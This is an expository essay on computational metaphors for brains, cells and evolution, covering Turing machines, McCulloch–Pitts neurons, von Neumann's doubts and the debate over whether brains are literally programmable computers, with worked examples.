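# Computational metaphors for brains, cells and evolution, and the limits of software engineers' analogies in other sciences

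## What does it mean to say that a brain, a cell or evolution computes?

Scientists have called brains computers since the 1940s and genomes programs since about 1961, and some call evolution an algorithm. Some writers mean these descriptions figuratively and others literally. The same sentence can express several claims of very different strength, so it helps to separate them before asking whether any of them is true.

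### Four claims about one listener

For example, when a twig snaps to a listener's left, the sound reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and the listener turns towards it. If the ears are treated as two points a distance *d* apart, and the twig is far away, in front of the listener, at an angle θ from straight ahead, the delay between the ears is *t* = (*d*/*c*) sin θ, where *c* is the speed of sound. With ears 20 centimetres apart and sound travelling at 340 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 milliseconds puts the twig about 31 degrees to the left. This simple formula is enough here, although heads also bend sound and listeners also use loudness and tone.

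In *Brains as computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette uses sound localisation to ask what we are claiming when we say that the listener's brain computes the direction of the twig. There are at least four possibilities.

The weakest claim is that a computer can simulate the listener. A simulation calculates a system's behaviour from a model of it, and is judged by how well its results match measurements, preferably ones not used to build the model. A match doesn't show whether the listener's brain calculates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that programs also simulate rocks, rivers, ecosystems and planetary systems, and it doesn't follow that a river is a computing device. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, published in 1952, is a dynamical description, meaning a set of equations for how quantities change over time (here, the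 voltage across the cell's membrane and the currents through it). A computer can solve the equations approximately by advancing in small time steps, for instance with a standard method called Runge–Kutta, but Brette notes that the voltage in a living cell does not change by Runge–Kutta steps.

A stronger claim is that the brain computes a function, which assigns one output to each input, in this case an angle to each delay. To support the claim, a researcher has to say which physical states count as which values (for example, that one pattern of firing stands for 31 degrees and another for 40) and then show that the right output follows from each input, including inputs the listener has not yet met. With headphones, an experimenter can set the delay at will and check whether the neural activity and the turning of the head follow it. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system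 and a computation it carries out *implementation*, and they disagree about what else it requires. Brette has the more basic worry that if "computes the direction" means only that people look the right way, "perceives the direction" would do just as well, and anyone who means more should explain what else they mean.

Third, the brain might run an algorithm, a finite procedure of elementary steps in a specified order. Many algorithms can produce the same function. One could compare the incoming delay with each entry in a stored list and return the angle beside the best match. Another could multiply the delay by *c*/*d* and find the angle whose sine is the result. A circuit might also settle into the right answer with no steps. All of these could turn the head equally well, so the headphone experiment cannot distinguish them if it records only where the listener turns. The researcher has to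 find the elementary operations in the tissue, and their order. Brette gives the solar system as an example of a system with no such operations. Planets obey laws, but nobody can break their motion down into a finite set of operations, so the laws are a model of the planets and not an algorithm that the planets run. Networks of idealised on-off neurons, by contrast, are algorithms in the full sense.

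The strongest claim is that the brain is a programmable computer. A program consists of instructions that someone or something can change to make the same machine do something else. To support this claim, researchers would have to identify which part of the brain holds the instructions and which part carries them out, then show that new instructions alone could give the same tissue a different job, such as judging pitch. Brette reserves the word "computer" for programmable things, while other neuroscientists use it more widely, so part of the disagreement over whether brains are computers is about what the word means.

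Each of these claims implies the weaker ones, but evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, an electronic circuit that integrates a smoothly varying voltage computes a function without going through discrete steps, and a machine that can only add runs an algorithm without being programmable.

The same questions apply to cells and to evolution. Some bacteria make a sugar-digesting enzyme only when the sugar is present. A chemist can simulate this response, and the enzyme output depends on the sugar input in an orderly way, but neither fact shows that the cell follows a procedure or that its DNA is a program. A biologist can also simulate an evolving population, but whether evolution *is* an algorithm depends on whether variation, survival and copying count as elementary steps, and on what determines their order.

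### A machine small enough to follow by hand

The idea of an algorithm is older than electronic computers. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and logicians wanted to know exactly what such a person could work out by rote. They called a rote procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one:

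- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- it produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake;
- a human being could carry it out with only pencil and paper;
- it calls for no insight or ingenuity.

A computable function is a function whose values some method of this kind can work out.

These conditions are informal, and "insight" in particular is hard to pin down. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced them with something exact. A Turing machine is an abstract device with three parts: a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the symbol under the head together settle what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. In symbols, if *Q* is the set of states and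 Σ the set of symbols, the rule table is a function

δ : *Q* × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × *Q*,

with L and R for a move to the left or right.

In *The Myth of the Turing Machine* (2002), the philosopher Chris Eliasmith describes a four-state machine that adds two numbers. A string of 1s on the machine's tape represents each number, a single 0 separates the two strings, and all the remaining squares hold 0s.

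| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1, move right, go to state 2 | write 1, move right, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | write 0, move left, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 0, move left, stay in state 3 | write 0, move left, go to state 4 |
| 4 | write 0, move right, halt | write 1, move left, stay in state 4 |

Suppose the tape holds 1 0 1, which stands for one plus one. The leftmost 1 is on square 1, where the machine starts in state 1. It halts after eight steps.

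| Step | State | Square | Reads | Writes | Moves | Squares 1 to 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | right | 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | left | 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | left | 1 1 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | left | 1 1 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | left | 1 1 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right, then halts | 1 1 0 |

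Step 2 fills the gap, which joins the two strings but leaves an extra 1. The machine then moves to the far end and erases the last 1 in step 5. The remaining steps return the head to the start of the answer. The same table turns 1 1 0 1 1 1 into five 1s, and it works for longer strings too.

The table contains no reference to addition. The machine manipulates 0s and 1s, which counts as adding only if someone reads strings of 1s as numbers. The table also doesn't specify what the machine is made of. Eliasmith imagines one version made of silicon and another that uses water flowing through pipes.

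The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes another adder, which represents each number *n* as *n* + 1 copies of the symbol 1. It erases the leftmost 1, fills the gap between the two numbers with a 1, and then returns to erase a second 1 from the left. Both machines compute the same function, addition, by different algorithms.

Eliasmith's adder has its rules built in, so it can only add. Turing's most important step was to put the rules on the tape. In his code, D followed by some number of As names a state, and D followed by zero or more Cs names a symbol. With 0 as symbol zero and 1 as symbol one, the adder's rule "in state 1, reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. A universal machine starts with a list of such strings on one part of its tape. On another part, it keeps a record of the tape, head position and state of the machine it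 is imitating. It searches the list for the rule that fits the latest record, writes the resulting record, and repeats. The list is a program in the sense used above, and replacing it with a different list makes the universal machine imitate a different machine.

A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can compute every computable function when given suitable instructions and unlimited time and memory. Ordinary laptops fit this definition except that their memory is finite. Even a universal system cannot compute most functions on the whole numbers, because there are more of these functions than there are Turing machines. Every Turing machine has a finite list of rules, so the machines can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but there are too many functions to number that way.

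Two systems are Turing-equivalent if they can compute the same functions given unlimited time and memory. They can still differ in how they compute them, how fast they run and what they are made of.

In the same year as Turing, the American logician Alonzo Church proposed two definitions of calculability that looked quite different, but both proved to cover exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Later definitions have covered the same set. This agreement is part of the case for the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical method can. "Mechanical" here describes the rote work of a person with pencil and paper. Whether a Turing machine could simulate every physical system, including brains, is a separate question. Logicians very widely accept the thesis, though it is hard to prove outright because it links an informal idea to a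 formal one. Turing described the status of a closely related thesis as "something between a theorem and a definition".

The word "algorithm" is no longer used only for procedures that a human clerk could carry out. Computer scientists now also study enzymatic and slime-mould algorithms, among others, and a basic step in an enzymatic algorithm may be the selective binding of an enzyme. A Turing machine can calculate what the enzymes will do, but it cannot do the binding. Someone who says that a cell runs an algorithm may mean a procedure that Turing's clerk could follow or something much looser, and needs to specify which.

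### Metaphor, analogy and literal claim

A sentence such as "the brain computes" may also be meant as an analogy or a metaphor. An analogy states how two things are alike. A metaphor borrows the vocabulary of one thing for another without stating the comparison, as when biologists speak of a genetic program or neuroscientists of the brain's hardware. Brette finds that neuroscience mostly works by metaphor. Neuroscientists write about algorithms of decision-making, neural codes, and reading and writing the brain, but only occasionally compare a brain with a computer explicitly. An analogy can be checked point by point, but a metaphor can be checked this way only after someone writes out the comparison.

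A literal claim that a system computes means that the system meets the definition of computing, not just that it is like a computer. For example, a working copy of Eliasmith's adder, in silicon or in water, would meet the definition of a device that adds. Philosophers disagree about such claims. Michael Kirchhoff has argued that computational models cannot be literally true of the real systems they describe, while Frances Egan defends the opposite view in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*.

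The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out a useful way to analyze analogies in a 1966 book. She listed the features of the two things in adjacent columns and sorted them into three groups. The positive analogy contains the features known to match, and the negative analogy contains those known not to match (she took both terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes). The neutral analogy contains features of the familiar thing that nobody has yet checked in the other.

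The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies Hesse's columns to a 1785 argument in which the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned from life on Earth to life on other planets. For Mars, the positive analogy includes an orbit around the sun, rotation on an axis, and gravity. The negative analogy includes Mars's much thinner air, which Reid did not know about. Life, the feature that interested Reid, is in the neutral analogy. Hesse also considered how the features within each column are related. Having a moon in common is a reason to expect life on Mars only if moons have something to do with life.

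The comparison between the listener and a computer can be sorted into the same columns. Both respond to inputs in an orderly way, but only the computer has a hard drive. Whether the listener's brain works through elementary steps in a fixed order starts out in the neutral column, and other similarities don't settle the question unless they bear on it. An analogy can still give us a reason to test a hypothesis. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that the next step was to test whether natural selection explained the facts.

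### Possible and explanatory descriptions

A brain, a cell or evolution can be described in computational terms without being explained. A description explains a behaviour when it identifies the parts and relations that produce it and predicts what changing them would do. Philosophers still disagree about whether computational models in neuroscience meet the standards of causal explanation. In *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, Brun compares several accounts and concludes that many of these models can meet those standards, but not all.

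Suppose two descriptions of the listener both give the correct angle for every delay. In one, the brain goes through a stored list entry by entry, from top to bottom, and stops at the first good match. In the other, the activity of many neurons settles together, without steps. The two are equally good summaries of where the listener turns. But if the brain does search a list, directions stored near the end should take longer to find, and damage to a single entry should spoil only that direction. The settling account doesn't predict this pattern, so an experimenter could choose between the two by timing the responses or silencing a few cells.

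## How did the brain come to be described as a computer?

Anatomists called the brain a machine long before computers existed. In 1665 the Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno argued that understanding this machine meant having to "dismantle it piece by piece" and see what the pieces do separately and together (quoted in *Peak Brain*, Los Angeles Review of Books). The biologist Matthew Cobb starts his history of neuroscience, *The Idea of the Brain*, with Steno's advice. In an article adapted from the book for the testing company TÜV SÜD, he points out that "machine" has meant very different things since then.

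### Pipes, wires and switchboards

In Steno's time, machines ran on water or clockwork. René Descartes compared nerves with the pipes that worked moving statues in royal gardens. He thought fluid ran from the brain through hollow nerves and swelled the muscles, which at least suggested how a brain could move a distant foot. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as reckoning, a kind of adding and subtracting. Cobb thinks these models could reveal only a little about the brain, and nobody now looks at it this way.

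In the nineteenth century, scientists compared the brain to a telegraph network. In *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, the media historian Benjamin Peters (2018) gives the example of the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought of the nervous system this way. A telegraph wire carries a signal between two fixed places, much as a nerve connects a fingertip with the spinal cord. The next comparison was with the telephone exchange, which added switching. An operator can connect one caller to many different people, so the same incoming signal can have different results. Cobb credits this comparison with allowing for flexible organisation and output. He writes that since the 1950s the dominant ideas have come from computing: feedback loops, information, codes and computation.

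### Neurons as logic

The computer entered this history in an odd way, because the theory that did most to prepare the comparison did not start from a computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from symbolic logic. Warren McCulloch worked in psychiatry at the University of Illinois, and Walter Pitts was a young logician. They made five simplifying assumptions about nerve cells:

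- a neuron either fires or does not;
- it fires when a fixed number of the synapses (contacts from other neurons) on it are excited at nearly the same time;
- the only delay that matters is the delay at each synapse;
- a single active inhibitory synapse prevents a neuron from firing;
- the connections never change.

"Neuron 1 fires at time *t*" is then a statement that is either true or false, and wiring neurons together combines such statements. Suppose a neuron needs two excited synapses to fire. If two other neurons each have two synapses on it, either can make it fire, so it computes OR. If each has only one, both must fire, so it computes AND. An inhibitory synapse provides NOT.

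McCulloch and Pitts used these parts to model an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment and is then removed produces a feeling of heat, but if it stays longer it feels cold. Let *H* and *C* stand for the firing of the skin's heat and cold receptors, and count time in synaptic delays. They wanted one neuron to signal a feeling of heat and another a feeling of cold, under these conditions:

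heat(*t*) = *H*(*t* − 1) OR [*C*(*t* − 3) AND NOT *C*(*t* − 2)]

cold(*t*) = *C*(*t* − 2) AND *C*(*t* − 1)

Two extra neurons, A and B, are enough. A repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. B fires one step after A fires and the cold receptor does not, which means the cold has just stopped. The heat neuron fires one step after either B or the heat receptor fires, and the cold neuron fires one step after A and the cold receptor fire together.

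| Time | Neurons firing when the cold lasts one step | Neurons firing when the cold lasts two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 2 | A | cold receptor, A |
| 3 | B | A, cold neuron |
| 4 | heat neuron | B |
| 5 | none | heat neuron |

The brief touch produces only heat, as in the illusion. The longer touch produces cold first, but the formula also gives a flash of heat after the touch ends. McCulloch and Pitts do not discuss this flash, and an experimenter could check whether people feel it.

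The method can produce a network that fires when any given logical condition holds on what the inputs did a fixed number of steps earlier, provided that the condition never requires firing after complete silence. Networks with loops can do more, because an impulse can circulate indefinitely and preserve a trace of an event from long ago. McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without proof, that a network with a tape it can read and write can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, it can compute only some of them, because a finite number of on-off neurons has a finite number of states.

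Learning changes connections, which breaks their fifth assumption, but they could replace a network that learns with an imaginary one that has fixed connections and extra loops and gives the same results. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and thought that real learning was a lasting change in the tissue. They also noted that any number of differently wired networks can satisfy the same logical expression, so one cannot tell from a patient's behaviour which network is in the patient's head. They still thought that a full specification of the network would give psychology everything it could hope to achieve.

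Biophysicists were already doing mathematical work on networks of neurons in 1943. According to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004), McCulloch and Pitts's paper of that year was new in using logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain the mind. It is less clear how much they owed to Turing. In the memoir *Warren and Walter*, a colleague who helped draw their paper's figures recalls that neither man knew at the time of Turing's paper or of the work under way on digital computers. The colleague is probably wrong about Turing's paper, since McCulloch and Pitts refer to Turing machines in their own.

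According to a recollection that Piccinini quotes, neurobiologists mostly ignored the theory, and the people it inspired went into what became artificial intelligence. The historian Lily Kay, in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, gives it a larger role in leading a turn in the 1940s towards studying the mind scientifically. Both accounts could be right, since a theory can fail to explain nerve cells and still persuade people that minds can be studied mathematically.

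### From neurons to the computer and back

The brain served as a model for the computer before most scientists had a computer to compare it with. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a design for one of the first computers to store its program in memory. He needed to explain what the parts did without tying the design to particular valves or circuits, and the work of McCulloch and Pitts gave him a way to do it. An introduction to the report on a Carleton College site describes how he borrowed their logical symbols, and biological words such as "organ" and "neuron". He treated the machine's switching elements as simplified neurons, leaving out the same biological complications as McCulloch and Pitts. The units for arithmetic, control and memory corresponded to the neurons that link sensation with action, and the input and output units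 to sensory and motor neurons.

Words have also passed in both directions between people and machines. "Computer" once meant a person who calculated, and by the late 1940s popular writers were calling the new machines giant brains. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, argue that the comparisons of brains with computers and of computers with brains have become entangled. Engineers, for example, took the word "memory" from human minds and used it for the part of a machine that holds numbers. Psychologists now describe people as encoding, storing and retrieving memories, much as one would describe a machine handling files. The shared word is poor evidence that brains and computers work alike, because people chose to apply it to both.

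Von Neumann became more doubtful about the comparison. Yale University invited him to give lectures in 1956, but cancer prevented him from delivering them, and the unfinished manuscript appeared in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. He begins with the neuron's all-or-nothing pulse, which makes the nervous system digital "prima facie", or at first sight. Peters shows that most of what follows is about the differences between brains and computers. Von Neumann estimated that a neuron was a hundred million to a billion times smaller than the artificial components of his day and thousands of times slower. He expected large natural systems to do many things at once and large artificial ones to work mostly in sequence.

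Von Neumann's best argument concerns errors. A computer solves a problem through a long chain of arithmetical operations, and each operation can magnify earlier errors. If 425 successive operations each enlarge an error by 5 per cent, it grows about a billionfold (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹). Computers of the time therefore carried ten or twelve decimal digits to get three or four accurate ones. But nerve cells seem to convey a quantity by how often they fire. They need about a hundred pulses to reach a precision of one part in a hundred, and would need a trillion for twelve digits. A system with such low precision cannot rely on long chains of arithmetic, so von Neumann concluded that the brain must reach its results in few successive steps. The retina, for example, substantially reorganises an image in only three steps. In the book's closing pages, which also circulate separately as *The Language of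 the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics*, he infers that whatever the brain uses for logic and mathematics must differ in structure from our own logic and mathematics.

Readers still disagree about whether von Neumann thought the nervous system was a universal computing machine. The essay *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) says he did, but that he saw its architecture as unlike his own computer's. Peters thinks he raised the possibility of universality only to set it aside. On either reading, he did not think the brain was organised like the EDVAC.

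### How the comparison spread

The founders of artificial intelligence were bolder. They opened their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, by conjecturing that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They then added that if a machine can do a job, someone can program an automatic calculator to simulate that machine. In *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks (2019) agrees with the conjecture but sees the second claim as a jump from machines of any kind to calculators in particular. He thinks that decades of ever faster chips kept researchers from going back to examine it. His complaint is fair as a description of what followed, but the founders' second claim was only about simulation, the weakest of the claims about the listener in the previous section.

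Brooks gives swimming jellyfish as a case where a vocabulary other than computation may fit better. Their muscles have to contract together, even though the signal from a central pacemaker has to travel further to reach some than others. In some species the signal weakens with distance, and muscle responds sooner to a weaker signal, which makes up for the delay. Brooks wonders whether synchronisation and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, would tell us more about this than calling it information processing.

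In *Mind as Computer* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein argue that scientists turn the tools they use every day into theories of the mind, and that colleagues accept these theories more readily once they use the same tools. Their model case is statistics. American psychologists began using significance testing routinely in the 1940s and early 1950s, and theories that described the mind as a statistician soon followed. In signal detection theory, which psychologists applied to perception from 1954, a person listening for a faint tone weighs the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a miss, much as a statistician does when testing a hypothesis.

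The computer followed a similar course. Turing and von Neumann had compared minds or brains with computers by the early 1950s, but most psychologists took little notice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked with computers, then presented programs as theories of human problem-solving, and such theories became common as computers arrived in psychology laboratories. The timing fits the thesis but does not prove it, since psychologists were also losing patience with behaviourism in those years and may have wanted theories about mental processes anyway. McCulloch and Pitts's work fits the thesis only if symbolic logic counts as a tool. Even if the thesis is right about where a theory came from, the theory still has to be tested by experiment.

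The philosopher Kate Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that computer metaphors make embodied cognition sound less plausible than it is. Embodied cognition, which she defends, is the view that the bodily systems for sensing and moving take a direct part in thinking rather than just supplying it with input. She cites a study in which students learned about myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, as a container. They easily accepted that it protects the nerve but struggled with the fact that it speeds up signals. One said, "I cannot imagine how myelin affects the traveling time of signals".

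Finley acknowledges that there is almost no direct research on the effects of computer metaphors, so she argues by analogy with studies like this one. Her argument gives some reason to be suspicious when someone finds a rival theory of the mind unimaginable, but much less reason to think the rival is true. It also doesn't answer a critic who points to a failed prediction of embodied cognition. Researchers could test her claim by describing the same findings to two groups, using computer language with only one, and asking each group to judge both theories.

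### Will the computer metaphor pass too?

Cobb thinks the computer metaphor may be reaching its limits, but also that the brain is more like a computer than a clock, and that advances in artificial intelligence might yet revive the comparison. His view is more guarded than the simple argument readers might draw from his history, that the computer metaphor will fade because every age compares the brain with its newest technology and all the earlier comparisons have faded.

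The argument's first premise is too strong. A reader of Steven Byrnes's essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (2026) remarked that nobody said the brain was an aeroplane when aeroplanes were new, and McCulloch and Pitts were not copying the latest machine. The second premise also needs qualifying, because parts of the old comparisons survived. Neuroscientists no longer think of a nerve as a telegraph wire, but they still think it carries electrical signals, and when they talk of circuits they keep the idea of switching from the telephone exchange. Four or five comparisons are also a small sample from which to predict the next one.

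Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that clockwork, hydraulics, telephone exchanges and silicon chips can all run algorithms, and that people kept comparing the brain to such machines because they had grasped, at least intuitively, that the brain runs one too. He is right about the machines. Some watches use gears to calculate the date, including leap years, and engineers in the 1940s built calculators from telephone relays. Hobbes's description of reasoning as reckoning also supports his argument.

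Other comparisons fit the algorithm explanation less well. A machine may be able to run algorithms without that being the reason somebody compared it with the brain. Descartes wanted his pipes to move muscles, and they did no arithmetic. A telegraph line mostly carries a message from one place to another. Cobb's fuller list of comparisons, as the Los Angeles Review of Books reports it, also includes voltaic piles (early batteries) and power grids, neither of which is an obvious device for running algorithms. More of these cases fit the idea that something travels through the body and controls what happens elsewhere. That would explain why nobody chose the aeroplane, but it is a weaker idea than an algorithm.

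Byrnes's use of the word "algorithm" makes his claim harder to test. One reader objected that the essay does not define it. Byrnes told another reader that an algorithm is an information-processing task, something a Turing machine could do. That describes a function to be computed and leaves open which steps, if any, the brain takes to compute it. His separate argument, about replacing most of the brain with a computer, does not depend on the history.

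The argument from past metaphors applies to some extent to details borrowed from particular machines, such as a central processor, a hard drive, or software separate from hardware. Comparing the brain to these may become outdated, as comparing it to telegraph wires did. These details already describe computers only loosely. Brooks notes that a single modern processor core can have about 180 instructions in progress at once, so the picture of one step after another is only partly accurate even for computers. The argument does not apply in the same way to the notion of a computable function, because Turing defined it without reference to any machine that anyone had built.

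## Is the brain literally a computer, or is the dispute about words?

The notion of a computable function lets us define a computer without mentioning chips, wires or engineers. In 2022 Blake Richards, of the Canadian AI institute Mila, and Timothy Lillicrap, of DeepMind, used such a definition to argue that the debate over whether the brain is a computer is a matter of semantics. They think both sides are right, because each means something different by "computer".

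### Two definitions

According to Richards and Lillicrap, computer scientists use the word "computer" for physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. The definition includes "in theory" because size, memory, time, noise and energy limit every real machine. Richards and Lillicrap also considered a looser definition, in which a computer is anything that carries out a computable function, but it would include a thrown ball, because we can calculate the ball's path. Computer scientists write about DNA computers and quantum computers, which work very differently from laptops, because these might one day serve as general-purpose machines.

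Most other people use "computer" to mean an electronic device. Psychologists and philosophers who know a little more usually mean von Neumann's design, in which a processor carries out instructions one at a time and a separate memory holds discrete symbols. By this definition, brains are not computers, or even much like them, because they do many things at once, spread their activity over many cells, and constantly act on the world that supplies their input.

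Richards and Lillicrap give three reasons for thinking that brains meet computer scientists' definition of a computer. Brain scientists generally accept that the brain is entirely physical. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program that a laptop can, given enough time. And artificial neural networks can provably compute any computable function, so real neural circuits presumably can too.

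The point about physics establishes only that the brain is physical machinery, which is also true of a bicycle. The point about pencil and paper is true almost by design, since Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by rote. But it concerns a literate adult with a supply of paper, which provides the unlimited memory, much like the tape that McCulloch and Pitts had to add to their networks. Brette points out that cats and young children have brains but cannot carry out a list of instructions. Richards and Lillicrap had already argued that even without paper, a person's only limits are memory, time and energy. Setting aside the memory limit has a clear meaning for a laptop, because an engineer can plug in more memory and run the same program. It is much less clear what a brain with more memory would be.

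### What the theorems prove

For the claim about artificial networks, Richards and Lillicrap cite work by Kurt Hornik and by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, studied networks in which signals pass once from input to output, without loops. With *n* units in the middle layer, such a network produces

*h*(*x*) = β₁ψ(*a*₁·*x* − θ₁) + … + βₙψ(*a*ₙ·*x* − θₙ),

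where *x* is the list of inputs, ψ is the response curve of the units, and the other symbols are weights and thresholds that a designer can choose. Suppose ψ is continuous, bounded and not constant. Hornik proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within the margin over the whole range. It may need an enormous number of units, and another function may need another network.

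This theorem is about approximation and does not make any of these networks universal. Each unit's response is bounded, so any single network's output is bounded too, and the network will fail to add numbers that are large enough. Eliasmith's adder, by contrast, can add strings of any length with only four states.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, did prove a result about Turing machines. Their networks have loops, and each unit's activation is a number between 0 and 1. To imitate a machine's tape, they treat the symbols on either side of the head as two stacks, which are lists that change only at the top, and they store a whole stack as one activation. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack 1 0 1, read from the top, is therefore

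*q* = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

To read the top symbol, the network calculates 4*q* − 2 and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Here 4*q* − 2 is about 1.44, so the result is 1, the correct symbol. To remove that symbol, it calculates 4*q* − 3, which gives 7/16, the code for the remaining stack 0 1. To add a symbol, it divides *q* by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. With operations like these and ordinary fractions as weights, 1,058 units are enough to build a universal machine.

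Since the number of units is fixed, the unlimited memory must come from unlimited precision. Changing the tenth symbol of a stack alters the activation by 2/4¹⁰, or about one part in 500,000. Changing the fiftieth alters it by about 10⁻³⁰. If a nerve cell conveys a quantity to one part in a hundred, as von Neumann estimated, it can hold about three symbols.

The result depends on the units' unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag note that with on-off units, the networks would again be limited to a finite number of states, as McCulloch and Pitts's were. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, who hope to make a single neural network do the work of a whole computer, also accept in *Neural Computers* (2026) that a network with finite precision and fixed memory cannot be Turing-complete. Siegelmann and Sontag also found that if the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute functions that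 no Turing machine can, which is another sign that these units are far from physical ones.

None of this is a particular objection to brains, because laptops are also finite. But Richards and Lillicrap's argument requires real neurons to be at least as capable as the units in the theorem, and it isn't obvious that noisy cells can store an arbitrarily long tape in a single number.

### Does a computer have to be programmable?

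Brette objects to the phrase "can in theory". An infinite pile of electronic components can compute any computable function, in the sense that someone could wire some of them into the right circuit, but the pile isn't a computer. It would be one if it included machinery that built the circuit from a user's instructions. Brette therefore reserves the word "computer" for programmable things, whether digital, analog or quantum. Even if some arrangement of neurons could compute any given computable function, that would not make the brain a computer in this sense, because the brain does not assemble neurons into circuits on instruction.

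Anyone who says that the brain is programmable has to explain what the program is and who changes it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it. Few neuroscientists now agree. Some say that evolution programs the brain, but Brette replies that natural selection does not write instructions with a goal in view. Others say that the brain programs itself by learning. Brette answers that a cat cannot program itself to play chess, because its learning follows particular biological rules and can't make arbitrary changes. An imaginary observer could perhaps rewire the cat's brain so that it played, but then the observer would be doing the programming.

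In an excerpt from his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette traces part of the confusion to the way scientists build models. In a model network, the neurons' activity changes while the model runs, but the connection weights stay fixed unless the modeller changes them. The activities are variables and the weights are parameters, which makes the weights look like a program and the modeller like a programmer. In a brain, the weights change too, through the brain's own processes, so Brette thinks only the modeller distinguishes variables from parameters.

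This is a good objection to arguments from McCulloch and Pitts's networks or Hornik's, where someone has to choose new weights for each new function. It works less well against Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network, which keeps the same weights whatever machine it imitates. That network can take a description of the machine as input, so it is programmable in Brette's own sense, though nobody has found such a network in a brain.

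Zhuge and colleagues define the two properties separately. A network is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some starting state of its memory makes it behave like that machine. It is universally programmable if, for every Turing machine, some sequence of *inputs* puts it into such a state. They also require that ordinary use not change what the network does, so that running it remains distinct from reprogramming it. Brains seem to meet this last requirement poorly, since people constantly learn from ordinary experience.

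Brette has changed his mind about whether a person can be a computer. In 2022 he accepted that an educated person who carries out the steps of multiplication might literally, if trivially, be one. In the book excerpt he writes that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer, because neither is programmable. His earlier view is easier to defend, because instructions can change what a person does without anyone rewiring them. If an experimenter tells a volunteer to press the left button for a red light and the right button for a green one, and then reverses the rule, the volunteer's behaviour changes at once.

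The instruction might leave behind a rule in the volunteer's head that some fairly stable mechanism uses, which would resemble a program. Or it might change the whole system in a way that can't be separated into rule and mechanism. Brette favours the second account. He quotes Anthony Bell, who argued in 1999 that computers, unlike brains, are built to keep their physical and logical set-ups from interfering with each other.

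### Slide rules, water and moths

Brette's definition also leaves out some devices that people have long called computers. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, mention the Antikythera mechanism, which dates from before 87 BC and predicted astronomical positions, and the MONIAC of 1949, which used flowing liquid to model an economy. Each did one kind of job. Bournez and Pouly say that people may or may not call these machines computers, and that the first truly programmable analog computer was Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyser of 1931.

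The Differential Analyser solved differential equations with mechanical integrators, parts whose output is the running total of their input. Suppose an operator connects two integrators in a loop and reverses the sign once on the way round. The two outputs then obey

*y*′ = *z* and *z*′ = −*y*,

and if *y* starts at 0 and *z* at 1, the machine traces out *y* = sin *t*. A different set of connections solves a different equation. The machine is programmable, but it reaches its answer by turning smoothly, with no sequence of elementary steps.

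Brette could call the Antikythera mechanism a calculator without weakening his argument. ENIAC, the American electronic machine of the 1940s, is a harder case for him. Bournez and Pouly describe it as a large collection of arithmetic machines and think "wired" describes its operation better than "programmed". If rewiring ENIAC counts as programming, it is harder to explain why the observer who rewires the cat isn't programming a computer. The best answer is probably that ENIAC was built for its users to rewire, whereas a cat has no parts meant for rewiring, but then whether something is a computer depends partly on its purpose.

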